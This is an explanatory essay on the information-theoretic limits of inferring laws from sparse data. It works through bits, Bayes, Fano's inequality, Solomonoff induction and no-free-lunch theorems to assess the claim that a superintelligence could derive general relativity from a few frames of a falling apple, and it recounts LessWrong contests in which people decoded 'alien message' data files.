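# What an intelligence can infer from sparse observations, and the information-theoretic limits on it

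## How information and hypotheses are counted

Inference from sparse observations means working out a law, a cause or a hidden fact from very little data. Detectives, physicists and codebreakers all do it. It is also the subject of a dispute about superintelligence, a hypothetical system that reasons far better than any human in every field. One side holds that people waste most of the information in their data, so a far better reasoner would need very little data. The best-known statement of this view is *That Alien Message*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, on the website Read the Sequences. He claims that a superintelligence would think of general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, by the third video frame of a falling apple. The other side replies that no amount of intelligence can extract a fact that the observations do not contain. Yudkowsky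 grants that a limit exists, but he objects that people hear the word "bounded" and picture a bound of everyday size, although the power of a supernova is bounded too. The two sides therefore disagree about where the limit lies, and in many cases arithmetic can settle that.

### Bits, priors and updating

Suppose one of 1,024 closed boxes holds a prize and an honest assistant answers yes/no questions about it. A guesser can ask whether the prize is among the first 512 boxes, then halve the remaining group with each further question, and find it after ten questions, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. Nobody can be sure of finding it with nine, because nine yes/no answers form only 512 patterns, so at least one pattern must stand for more than one box. Each of the ten answers carries one bit, the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely. Thirty-three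 bits are enough to pick out one person from the eight billion alive.

Probability theory describes the same search in more general terms. The 1,024 possibilities make up the guesser's hypothesis space, the set of explanations that a reasoner considers possible. The prior is the probability that the reasoner gives to each hypothesis before seeing the data, here 1/1,024 for every box. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the observed data would have turned up if that hypothesis were true. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

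P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

The result is the posterior, the reasoner's new probability for the hypothesis, which becomes the prior for the next observation. When the assistant is honest, every likelihood is 1 or 0, so updating simply rules out boxes.

Now suppose the assistant gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, at random, and the first answer puts the prize in the first half. Boxes in that half have a likelihood of 0.9 and the others 0.1, and the overall probability of hearing this answer was 0.5. The probability of each box in the first half therefore rises from 1/1,024 to 1.8/1,024, and that of each box in the second half drops to 0.2/1,024, so no box is ruled out. Before the answer, the guesser's uncertainty about which half held the prize was one bit. The 90/10 split leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the answer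 supplied about 0.53. At that rate, 10 bits take about 18.8 answers, so the guesser needs at least 19 to be wrong only rarely.

Nineteen is a minimum, and simple methods do much worse. Someone who asks the original ten questions and trusts every reply finds the prize only 35% of the time. Asking each question five times and going with the majority takes 50 answers and still fails about 8% of the time. Better methods choose each question based on the earlier replies and get closer to 19.

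Fano's inequality, which carries the name of the MIT information theorist Robert Fano, is the general form of this calculation. Take N equally probable hypotheses and data that hold, on average, I bits about which one is true. If P is the probability that a guesser ends up with the wrong one, then

h(P) + P × log₂(N − 1) ≥ log₂ N − I

where h(P) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes/no event with probability P. Ten of the unreliable answers hold at most 5.3 bits between them, and with N = 1,024 the inequality then puts the error rate at 37% or more. It has no term for the guesser's ability, so the figure is the same for a child and for a superintelligence.

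Under the data-processing inequality, a result computed from the data alone cannot contain more information about the source than the data did. Enlarging a blurred photograph, for example, adds no information about the scene. A neural network can turn the blur into a sharp face, but the extra detail comes from the faces in its training data and may be wrong for the person in the photograph.

A better reasoner can gain from knowledge of that kind. If the guesser knows that the organiser only uses boxes whose number is a multiple of 64, there are 16 candidates left and four honest answers are enough. The inequalities limit what the answers contribute, not what the guesser already knew. They also assume that the guesser makes perfect use of both, which people seldom do.

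### Surprising observations

Yudkowsky states the limit similarly in his essay. He writes that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a reasoner learns nothing about a quantity from a bit that is uncorrelated with it across the worlds the reasoner considers possible. He also writes that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. The boxes show why this last limit holds only in expectation.

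Let p be the total probability that the guesser gives to a "yes". If the assistant is honest, a "yes" eliminates the "no" boxes, which hold probability 1 − p, and a "no" eliminates the "yes" boxes, which hold p. On average the answer eliminates p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p) of the probability, with a maximum of one half at p = 1/2.

A single surprising observation can give far more information than the average, but nobody can plan on getting one. Suppose the guesser asks whether the prize is in box 417 and hears "yes". That answer had a probability of 1 in 1,024, so it gives ten bits and rules out the other 1,023 boxes. The other 1,023 times out of 1,024, the answer is "no" and rules out only one box, so the question gives about 0.011 bits on average.

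Observations can also have more than two possible outcomes. A single reading with a million equally likely values carries about 20 bits, so the number of measurements or pictures somebody has is a poor measure of how much information they have.

### Solomonoff induction

Unlike the boxes, laws of nature do not come with a ready-made list of possibilities and an obvious prior. A reasoner who wants to count rival theories first has to decide which ones to include and how much weight to give each. In 1964, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed including every computable hypothesis and giving the simpler ones more weight.

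The measure of simplicity goes by the name of the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a thousand 9s in a row with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop prints the 9s. The random number has no pattern, so a program that prints it has to contain the whole number, which takes about 3,300 bits.

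Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and updates on the data, gives a string x the probability

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum counts each program once, leaving out copies padded with extra bits at the end. Equivalently, M(x) is the probability that a universal machine fed with coin flips produces output that starts with x. A program one bit longer is half as likely to come up by chance, so it has half the weight. The predicted probability that symbol a comes next is M(xa) divided by M(x).

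Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate the preference for simplicity with a man who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. He expects the next to be 4, although it would be 5 if the street used 1 followed by the prime numbers. Both hypotheses fit the three houses perfectly, so their likelihoods are equal and his expectation of 4 comes entirely from the prior.

In the simplest case, the data are an endless string of 0s and 1s from a program K bits long, and guessing the symbol that M considers more likely gives at most K wrong guesses. That program alone contributes 2^(−K) to the sum, so M gives the true string a probability of at least 2^(−K), however much of it has arrived. This probability is the product of the probabilities that M gave to each successive symbol. Each wrong guess at least halves the product, because M gave the true symbol a probability of one half or less. There can therefore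 be at most K wrong guesses, or 1,000 for a 1,000-bit program.

Solomonoff extended the result in 1978 to processes that involve chance. If μ is the true process, then the sum over all predictions of the expected squared difference between M's probability and μ's stays below

K(μ) × ln 2 + a constant

A single observation can remove much of that budget, because it can shorten the description of what is still to be learned. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of an image with a complexity of about a million bits that repeats forever. At the start, the bound allows on the order of a million errors. Once the image has appeared, the shortest program for the rest only has to repeat it, and the bound on future errors is close to zero.

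### What the bound leaves open

Solomonoff's bound is weakest when data is sparse. A limit of 1,000 errors is no constraint when there are only 300 symbols to predict. Hutter (2001), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls the bound the key result that justifies the method "for long sequences of low complexity". The method may make far fewer errors on a short sequence than the bound allows, but whether it does depends on the details of the prior.

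One of those details is the machine U, because a program that is short in one programming language can be long in another. Since a translator between the two languages has a fixed length, changing the machine changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. This constant hardly matters when the data are long, but it can decide the outcome when they are short. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, however complicated, one could build a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. They answer that such a machine would be unnatural, because the string would have to be built into it, and that a natural machine should have a short translator on some agreed reference machine.

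Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, reply that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. They also describe the opposite problem, a machine with no program of m bits or fewer. On such a machine, the method is not guaranteed to make fewer than m errors, so the guarantee is useless to a reasoner with only m observations. The more serious failures they describe concern AIXI, an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to choose actions. A sufficiently bad prior can keep AIXI on one fixed course of behaviour for as long as it expects tolerable rewards, so it never collects the observations that would correct the prior. A predictor that only observes receives its data regardless, so a bad prior causes only a limited number of extra errors.

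The guarantee also covers only prediction, not true explanation. M averages over all the programs that fit the data, and Rathmanner and Hutter stress that good predictions do not require identifying the correct one. If two programs would always produce the same data, no observation changes their relative weights. μ is the process that generates the reasoner's data, so its complexity includes the bridge rule, the part of a hypothesis that specifies how the world produces that data, such as where the camera is and how it works. A system could in principle predict every pixel of a film without containing the law of gravity in any form that a physicist could extract and use elsewhere.

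Then there is the matter of computation. Nobody can compute K or M exactly, because no general procedure can tell whether a short program that is still running will ever print the string. Rathmanner and Hutter regard the method as a gold standard for approximations, much as perfect play is for chess programs. How much an approximation loses is a recent question. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, let η stand for the extra prediction loss of an approximate predictor, in bits, averaged over the strings that the exact method considers likely. For a process of complexity K, they prove, the total error can be as high as the order of

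K + η × 2^K

and for infinitely many processes some approximation within η really is that bad. With η at a millionth of a bit, and constant factors aside, the second term is about 1 for a complexity of 20 and about 10²⁴ for a complexity of 100.

Their proof takes an opening stretch of data that is very improbable under the exact method and replaces the predictions that follow it with coin flips. This adds almost no error on average, since that opening hardly ever occurs, but a process that always starts that way gets the full error. When Li and Teng average over processes according to the prior, the extra error shrinks to the order of η. An approximate reasoner can therefore predict very well on typical problems and very badly on a rare one, and a strange new physics known from a handful of observations could easily be one of the rare ones. This is a worst-case result, though, so a particular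 approximation may still do well on a rare problem.

### Why some prior is unavoidable

Although so much depends on the prior, a learner cannot do without one and let the data decide. The American mathematician and physicist David Wolpert and others proved this in the 1990s with the no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. Every morning someone guesses, from the earlier mornings alone, whether that day's bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories. A guessing rule fixes a guess for each of the seven pasts that can precede a guess, which makes 128 possible rules.

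Each of the 128 rules is right every time in exactly one of the eight histories, wrong once in three of them, wrong twice in another three, and wrong every time in one. If all eight histories are equally probable, every rule is wrong half the time on average, so a rule that predicts more of the same does no better than one that predicts a change.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue convincingly against the conclusion, drawn by some readers of the no-free-lunch theorems, that no learning method is better than any other. Equal probability for every history is itself a prior, and a peculiar one, because under it the first two mornings have no correlation with the third. Adopting it means assuming that learning is impossible. The theorems still show that every rule from data to conclusions must have an inductive bias, a preference for some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. Wolpert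 makes the related point in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that a learner's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it meets, so even cross-validation, the routine practice of testing a model on data held back from its training, implies a prior over problems.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a bias toward simplicity is enough for every interesting problem, with no special knowledge of the field. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) contains the narrower claim that this bias is sufficient for learning where the data have low complexity. The narrower claim is safer. Simple theories have worked well so far, but people learned this by observing the world, and a reasoner without that experience would be taking a gamble, though probably a good one.

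### Four questions

Anyone who claims that a reasoner could infer a great deal from very little owes an answer to four questions.

1. Is the information in the data? A fact is identifiable if the available kind of data could settle it, given enough of them. The time that a pendulum takes over a small swing depends on its length and on gravity and not on the mass of the bob, so ten thousand timed swings reveal nothing about the mass.
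2. How many rivals must the data exclude? The count is in bits, after allowing for redundancy, the part of the data that the rest would have predicted, and for noise, variation that carries no information about the question. A hypothesis that starts out a million times less probable than its rival needs about 20 bits of evidence in its favour just to draw level.
3. Who supplied the prior? One observation's posterior is the next one's prior, so an expert who reads a lot from a glance is also using years of earlier data. Evolution, schooling and a training set can all play this part, and their bits belong in the account as well.
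4. Can anyone carry out the search? The data may leave a single hypothesis standing that nobody is able to find. A computer that tested a billion billion programs per second would need about 40,000 years to get through all those that are 100 bits long, so a reasoner has to find some structure in the problem that lets it skip nearly all of them.

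## Three frames of a falling apple

In a 2008 essay available on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a Bayesian superintelligence, one that updates its probabilities exactly by Bayes' theorem, connected to a webcam. He writes that by the third frame of a falling apple, it would have invented general relativity as a hypothesis "under direct consideration", though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's mechanics. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw how a bent blade of grass holds its shape.

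He gives two reasons. The first is that a reasoner can have the mathematics without having seen the physics. For example, the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces some sixty years before Einstein needed it. The second, in his view, is that the laws of physics are not very complicated "in an absolute sense". Both reasons rest on his argument that the limit on inference is far above anything people have achieved. To illustrate this limit, he imagines someone with infinite computing power who simulates every universe with simple physics and looks for those in which an Earth receives exactly the same data. That person could use any correlation between the data and the world, however faint.

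This argument is sound, but a high limit on the total information in the data does not guarantee that any particular fact is there. A film can contain a lot of information but none about general relativity. Yudkowsky also does not expect anyone to reach the limit. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will not come close to using its data efficiently.

In 2025 he returned to the theme with Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligence. The book's online supplement includes the page *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. Yudkowsky and Soares concede there that even a civilisation of brilliant minds must sometimes wait for results. They reply that thinking can often replace a test, because earlier observations already contain the answer. Their example is Einstein,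 who impresses them for reaching relativity "from so little data". They argue that careful thinkers did not need the eclipse photographs of 1919 to accept his theory, since it already explained a feature of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. (They say that this test took eight years, which is doubtful, because Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse.)

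The 2025 version is easier to defend than the apple version, because Einstein's "little data" included centuries of astronomy and a working theory of light, neither of which the webcam provides.

### titotal's reply

In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long reply to the apple passage. The reply takes the passage to mean that three frames, with no other information, would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the superintelligence's list. According to that law, any two masses m and M attract each other with a force

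F = G × m × M / r²

where r is the distance between them and G is a constant of nature. On the same reading, one frame of an apple and one of grass would give general relativity a decently high probability.

Yudkowsky's claim was weaker than this. He put general relativity on the list without saying how high, and he said only that the machine "might" guess it from one frame. titotal mentions a weaker reading, in which the machine invents the equations the way mathematicians invent exotic geometries, but sets it aside because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce them. Other readers have also read the passage in the strong sense. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI called it "Exhibit A" for a habit of overstating what infinite intelligence alone can do.

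In the reply, titotal concedes that one picture already rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple has turned slightly by the second picture, a reasoner could work out that it is a solid object in three-dimensional space, because marks near the middle of the red patch shift further than marks at its edges, some vanish on one side while others appear on the opposite side, and nothing similar happens outside the patch. The third frame shows that speed can change. After that, titotal argues, the returns diminish quickly, because frame 21 adds little to the first twenty once the pattern is clear. A large number of pixels doesn't guarantee much information either. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on in a dark room records about as much as a toy camera would.

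One objection is that many causes could explain why the apple in the film speeds up as it falls. The camera might be on a steadily accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, a hidden property similar to electric charge might pull objects down, or objects might naturally accelerate until something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it, with its centre six or seven orders of magnitude further away. titotal thinks this counts heavily against Newton's explanation under Ockham's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler explanation.

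This is the weakest of the objections. A prior that favours short descriptions penalises long hypotheses, and "a mass of 10²⁵ kilograms" is no longer than "a mass of 37 kilograms". Someone who sees ground reaching the edge of the frame will also suspect that it continues. The planet hypothesis is still at a disadvantage, though a smaller one than it seems, because it needs a mass, a radius and a law of attraction, whereas "everything accelerates downwards at the same rate" needs one number.

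### Two apples and a breeze

titotal then imagines two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. In a film they fall side by side and show no sign of approaching each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. The attraction exists, but it is far too weak to see. Several of the figures in the post are wrong, and they are easy to recompute. The force is

6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

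and dividing by the mass of one apple gives its acceleration, 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². The post gives the same number for the force and the acceleration, so it probably left out the division. For the collision time, the pull grows as the apples approach, and two small masses released from rest meet after (π/2) × √(r³ / (2G(m + M))) seconds, about 107,000.

| Two 0.1 kg apples, 0.5 m apart | titotal | Recalculated |
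|---|---|---|
| Force between them | 2 × 10⁻¹² N | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² N |
| Acceleration of each | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Distance each moves in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they meet | 5 days | about 30 hours |

The correction does not change the conclusion. An apple takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, and in that time the pull of the other apple moves it by about 3 × 10⁻¹² metres. If each pixel covers a millimetre of the scene, that movement is nearly 400 million times smaller than a pixel. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the gravitational force between the two apples. Averaging over a vast number of films would not necessarily help, because two apples alter the flow of air around each other and might drift towards each other for that reason.

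Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in a laboratory in 1798. He needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a rod on a thin wire that twisted under tiny forces, and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal argues more generally that a scientist has to isolate one variable at a time, and that this doesn't happen by accident when someone films an apple.

### What three positions can show

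Under constant acceleration, the apple's height follows a parabola, y = a + bt + ct², where t is time and a, b and c are adjustable numbers. Three frames give three heights, and some choice of a, b and c will always match them exactly, however the apple moved. Testing whether the acceleration is constant therefore takes at least four frames.

Suppose the camera takes 30 frames per second, each pixel covers a millimetre and the apple starts from rest in the first frame. It has then fallen 0, 5.4, 21.8 and 49.1 mm in the first four frames, which the camera records as 0, 5, 22 and 49 pixels. The parabola through the first three readings gives

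3 × 22 − 3 × 5 + 0 = 51 pixels

for the fourth. The film shows 49. Rounding explains the gap, since each reading may be off by half a pixel and the errors can add up to four pixels in this formula. But four pixels is a large margin when the acceleration is only about 11 pixels per frame per frame. An acceleration that shrank by a third of its first value with every frame would pass the same test. A reasoner who can locate the apple to a tenth of a pixel reduces the margin to about 4%, and later frames reduce it further.

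Tracking many marks on the apple's skin does not get around this, because they all belong to one object that falls once. The marks do show how the apple turns, and averaging their positions locates its centre more precisely.

The reasoner also does not know the scale. It measures an acceleration of 11 pixels per frame per frame, but converting this to metres and seconds requires the width of a pixel and the time between frames. If a pixel spans one millimetre and the frames are a thirtieth of a second apart, the acceleration is 9.8 m/s², the value on Earth. The same pictures would also fit an apple falling on the Moon if the camera took 12 frames per second, or if it took 30 and the apple were 1.3 cm wide. People who watch the film know how big apples are from sources outside the film.

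Units are a human convention, so a superintelligence could measure everything in apple widths and frames. But relativity matters only when speeds approach that of light or gravity is very strong, and the reasoner would still have to find out how fast light travels in these units. Light covers roughly 125 million apple widths between one frame and the next, so nothing in the film would show a delay in its arrival.

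### Why a longer film of the same fall does not help

The accelerating spaceship is the most interesting of the rival causes because it is close to Einstein's view. In general relativity no force acts on a freely falling apple. The ground pushes the camera upwards, and the apple appears to accelerate because the camera does. This explains why different objects fall at the same rate. In Newton's theory they do so only because the mass that gravity pulls on happens to equal the mass that resists acceleration. Seeing two different objects fall together could therefore give a very good reasoner a reason to think about geometry. This is probably the best argument that such a film would bring general relativity to mind.

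The film could distinguish a planet from a spaceship only by showing that the pull weakens with height or points towards a centre, as it does on a planet. Over a one-metre fall, the weakening shifts the apple by about 50 nanometres compared with constant acceleration. The pull towards a centre brings two apples half a metre apart closer together by about 80 nanometres. Good software can locate an object to perhaps a hundredth of a pixel, which is 10,000 nanometres here. Air resistance holds the apple back by about 3 mm over the same fall, some fifty thousand times the shift from weakening gravity. A lens that distorted the scene by one part in twenty million would produce an error as large as that shift.

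titotal also asks why the force should fall off with the square of the distance rather than the cube. An inverse-cube law would change the 50 nanometres to about 80, so the film cannot answer. The prior can do some of this work, however. An influence that spreads out evenly from a point in three dimensions thins out with the area of a sphere, which grows as the square of the radius. A reasoner who has worked out that space has three dimensions has a good reason to prefer the inverse square before measuring anything.

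The differences between Newton's theory and Einstein's are smaller still. General relativity changes the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface by a fraction of about

GM / (Rc²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

where M and R are the mass and radius of the Earth and c is the speed of light. For a one-metre fall this comes to 0.7 nanometres, more than a million times smaller than the pixel. Better cameras would not settle the matter, because the observer does not know in advance how strong gravity is and reads it off the film. A Newtonian who chose a value larger by less than one part in a billion would match Einstein's prediction at every frame. The strength of gravity differs by half a percent between the equator and the poles, about seven million times the correction, so nothing about such a value would look odd.

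After this adjustment, the remaining difference is of the order of v²/c², where v is the apple's speed. At the end of the fall v is 4.4 metres per second, and the difference is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton. In terms of the four questions, the choice between Newton and Einstein is not identifiable from films of this kind with any practical camera, even with a million frames.

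### A kilobyte of law and megabytes of picture

Readers who defended Yudkowsky in the comments on the reply made a different calculation, comparing the length of the laws of physics with the size of the images. One estimated that a program stating general relativity or quantum field theory, the modern theory of particles and forces, would take less than a kilobyte, about 8,000 bits. A few images hold megabytes, so a reasoner that used every bit would have far more data than it needed to pick out the right laws. They also pointed out that the fall is the least informative part of the film, since shadows, highlights, the texture of the apple's skin and the bending of light in water drops all carry more information.

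They are right about the fall. If the picture is 720 pixels high and the reasoner can locate the apple to a tenth of a pixel, there are 7,200 possible heights, which gives about 13 bits per frame, or about 39 bits for three frames. The raw film is far larger. Each frame has 1,280 × 720 pixels, with three colours per pixel and 8 bits per colour, so three frames take up about 66 million bits.

Much of this is redundancy and noise. The background hardly changes, so the second and third frames mostly repeat the first. If random sensor errors typically shift each value by two brightness levels out of 256, they take up about three of its eight bits, or 25 million bits in all. The remainder is still far more than 8,000 bits. But the total matters less than the number of bits that favour one theory over another. Newton's theory, Einstein's theory and a constant downward pull all lead to the same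 pixels, so the film can rule out many other possibilities without changing the odds among these three.

Light seems more promising. One commenter suggested that the reasoner could study the light on the apple, derive Maxwell's equations (the laws of electricity and magnetism), and from them derive relativity. Getting to Maxwell's equations is the difficult step. A webcam records three totals for each pixel, one for each of three broad bands of colour, which is not enough to reconstruct a spectrum. titotal adds that even a full spectrum would be of limited use to a reasoner who does not know what temperature is, because a glowing object's spectrum depends on its temperature. Blurring at the edge of a shadow and bending in a drop of water might suggest that light is a wave, but sound and water waves do the same things, so this would not lead to Maxwell's equations in particular.

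The bent grass has similar problems. A reasoner could model the blades as thin strips under a downward pull and get similar shapes. But a blade's curve depends on its stiffness and weight together, so a stiff, heavy blade can have the same curve as a soft, light one. The stiffness comes from cells that no webcam can resolve.

### The cost of the bridge rule

Another reply concerns the length of the hypothesis, which needs a bridge rule connecting the physical laws to the film. Here the bridge rule has to describe a planet with apples on it, the camera's position, its lens and sensor, and the order in which the numbers arrive. One sceptic argued in the comments that the bridge rule is much longer than the laws, and expected a Solomonoff-style prior to give most of the probability to theories with simpler bridge rules but more complicated laws than Newton's.

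A defender answered that the bridge rule might amount to a hundred or a thousand items, each about as long as Newton's mechanics, for a total of about a megabyte, which is still smaller than the film. But the physical model must also describe the film more briefly than a rival with no planet or camera in it, just a flat picture of a red patch that moves down the screen. This rival is much shorter at the start, but it has to list every shadow and highlight separately, while a physical model derives many of them from the position of the lamp. With enough varied footage, the physical model gives the shorter description. Three nearly identical frames give it little opportunity to save a megabyte, and even if it does, the savings come from modelling light and solid objects, with almost none from the law of gravity.

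The megabyte estimate may be too pessimistic, at least for an ideal reasoner. If a short program can generate the whole history of a universe, the bridge rule only has to specify where and when the camera is and how to read its sensor. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres. Dividing that into 10 cm cubes and its age into thirtieths of a second gives about 5 × 10¹⁰² combinations of place and moment, and picking out one takes about 340 bits. Specifying how to read the sensor takes more bits, but possibly less than a megabyte. Only a reasoner that can simulate universes and search them for the camera would benefit, and no physical computer could do that. Nobody has calculated the length of a full bridge rule, so we don't know how the ideal reasoner would rank the candidates.

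titotal has one more objection, which applies to any reasoner. The two pictures in the post are fakes. The apple is from a computer-generated video and the grass from a project in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and the code behind neither contains Newton's gravity or Einstein's. A superintelligence that deduced general relativity from them would have deduced something that played no part in making them. It would also have to consider that it might live in a simulation, whose builders would have no reason to program more physics than an apple needs.

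Some commenters replied that a program for drawing realistic apples is longer than the laws of physics, and that the existence of a picture is evidence of a world with people who make pictures. Both points are reasonable. An animator copies the look of real apples, so even a fake carries some information about the world outside. It might show roughly how fast things fall there, if the animator was careful. The animator would not copy the relativistic correction, because no animator has ever seen it.

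### Writing down, ranking and confirming

Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish between writing a theory down, ranking it high among its rivals, and confirming it against them.

A mind that had explored geometry thoroughly could state Einstein's equations, as one possible set of laws among many, before seeing any picture. But it could not get there by blind search. If the theory takes 1,000 bits to state, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates of that length, so getting it onto a list of a million (about 2²⁰) takes about 980 bits of information. The apple's positions supply at most 39, so nearly all the rest must come from the reasoner's mathematical knowledge and its sense of which laws are natural. On this reading, Yudkowsky's claim is plausible for a powerful enough reasoner, but it is almost as plausible for one that has seen no frames.

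Ranking is harder to judge, because it depends on how long the theories are. Einstein's equations take up one short line, and several commenters thought they might be as simple as Newton's law, or simpler. But the symbols in that line stand for curvature and other concepts, which make the theory much longer for a mind that has to define them first. A constant downward pull needs none of these concepts. If general relativity and its planet take 500 bits more than the constant pull, the prior odds against them are about 10¹⁵⁰ to one, and the film does not change those odds. Computing speed doesn't matter here, since Solomonoff's prior counts only the length of a program. The gap would be considerably smaller for a reasoner with evidence about light and electricity, because general relativity is a fairly natural extension of what that evidence shows.

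Confirming the theory takes observations for which rival theories predict different results. titotal names the two that mattered historically. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun advances 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, on the modern figure (the post says 38). An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. A typical webcam pixel covers about 170 arcseconds of sky. One defender suggested that any picture of the night sky would show gravity bending light, but the Sun bends light from stars at right angles to it by only about 0.004 arcseconds, some 40,000 times smaller than a pixel.

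A theory can deserve attention well before anyone confirms it. In Read the Sequences' *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky points out that scientists have to choose which ideas to test before they have the experimental results, and that the official rules of science don't cover how to choose. Builders don't always have to wait for confirmation either. According to the supplement If Anyone Builds It, the first GPS satellites carried one clock setting that used Einstein's theory and another that did not, so they would work either way. This is practical with two candidate theories but impossible with a million, so the builder would first need evidence to narrow the list.

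## Unknown files posed as alien messages

The remark about the apple is the moral of a short story that takes up most of *That Alien Message*, on Read the Sequences. In the story, stars all over the galaxy begin to flicker, one every second. Each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, and astronomers record each change as a bit. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when they have 4,194,304 bits.

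The scientists in the story work out the layout from repetition. The second group of 32 bits differs from the first in only seven places. Two random groups would differ in 16 places on average, and in seven or fewer only about once in 950 tries, so the sequence is probably redundant. After five hours, at the 16,385th bit, the message begins to roughly repeat itself. The bits before that point make 512 groups of 32, which suggests rows of 512 cells. Some 8-bit patterns are more common than others, but only when they line up with the quarters of each group, so each cell seems to hold four 8-bit numbers. The whole message is then a grid of 256 rows.

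After years of work, two explanations remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells all change step by step according to a fixed rule. Occasionally, gifted students who have never studied the data get the first 32 rows and build models, which are then tested on how well they predict the other 224. The test uses unseen rows because a model fitted to the whole grid may match only its accidental patterns, which don't help predict new rows. The 224 rows hold about 3.7 million bits, so a model that needs one bit fewer than its rival for every hundred bits of data saves almost 37,000 bits in total.

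A second grid arrives ten years later. Its first 128 bits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like the next state predicted by the leading automaton hypotheses. The third grid shows how the movements change, and people have to revise the equations substantially. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected. The equations are still too incomplete to describe a whole universe, and people keep guessing at the missing laws.

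Yudkowsky argues that real people would do as well if they had ten years for each frame. This would hold even if they had never seen a three-dimensional scene projected onto a flat surface, because mathematicians would have invented projections anyway. A story cannot prove this, since its writer decides what the data contain. But several people have since created files, presented them as messages or sensor readings from aliens, and waited to see what others could infer from them.

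### Two thousand numbers from a short rule

In the summer of 2022, members of LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, were arguing about whether the story was realistic. One of them posted a file, supposedly from a friend at NASA, and gave the others two weeks to find the process that had produced it, which they did in two days.

The file consists of 2,095 numbers, all produced by one rule from the starting values 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. The rule works through the list from the front and adds new numbers at the end. At each step it takes the next two numbers, x and y. If either is greater than 2 in size, it adds x/2 and moves forward one place. Otherwise it adds

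xy + 1, x − y and y − x

and moves forward two places. The first step takes 1.3 and 2.1 and adds 0.65. The next adds 1.05, and the one after that takes −0.5 and 0.65 and adds 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

The solvers first worked out the number format. The data nearly repeated every eight bytes, and every eighth byte was almost always 63, 64, 191 or 192. Computers usually store a fractional number in 64 bits, as a sign, a power of two and a string of digits, and those four values are typical of numbers that are neither very large nor very small. When they read the file this way, every value lay between −4 and 4.2, and the first few were tidy decimals.

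They then looked for relationships between the numbers. One participant compared the bits of every pair and found that the close matches lay along straight lines, so each number seemed to depend on others at a fixed fraction of its own position in the list. Others noticed that a number often came just before its own negative. The eventual winner saw that some numbers were half of an earlier one, and from there found the product and the differences. The winning program reproduces the 16,760-byte file exactly in fewer than 500 characters, whereas a standard zip program only reduced the file to about 10,000 bytes.

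The organiser counted the result as a point in favour of intelligence but thought the puzzle had been too easy. The file used a standard format and recorded every step of the process, whereas real measurements usually sample a small part of a larger system. One sceptic in the original argument was disappointed for a similar reason, because they had excluded trivial formats from their claim that unknown files are hard to read. The format also caused confusion, and the organiser suspected that many people had rejected it despite the evidence because aliens were unlikely to use a human standard.

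The task in the harder sequel, *Challenge*, was to find another short program, about as long and complex as the earlier solution. The program used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists, and took nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. Its author said they would be "shocked if anyone solved this one", and no solution had appeared among the replies by May 2024. The lack of a solution is weak evidence of difficulty because, as one commenter suspected, many people may have used up their effort and interest on the earlier contest.

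A better reason to think the problem is hard is that a solver still has to find the program that produced the file, even though the file is probably long enough to single it out. If the program takes 300 bits in its most compact form, there are up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ candidates of that length, and even a fast version of the right one would take about six seconds to run. In the earlier contest, by contrast, a solver could discover the halving without knowing the rest of the rule.

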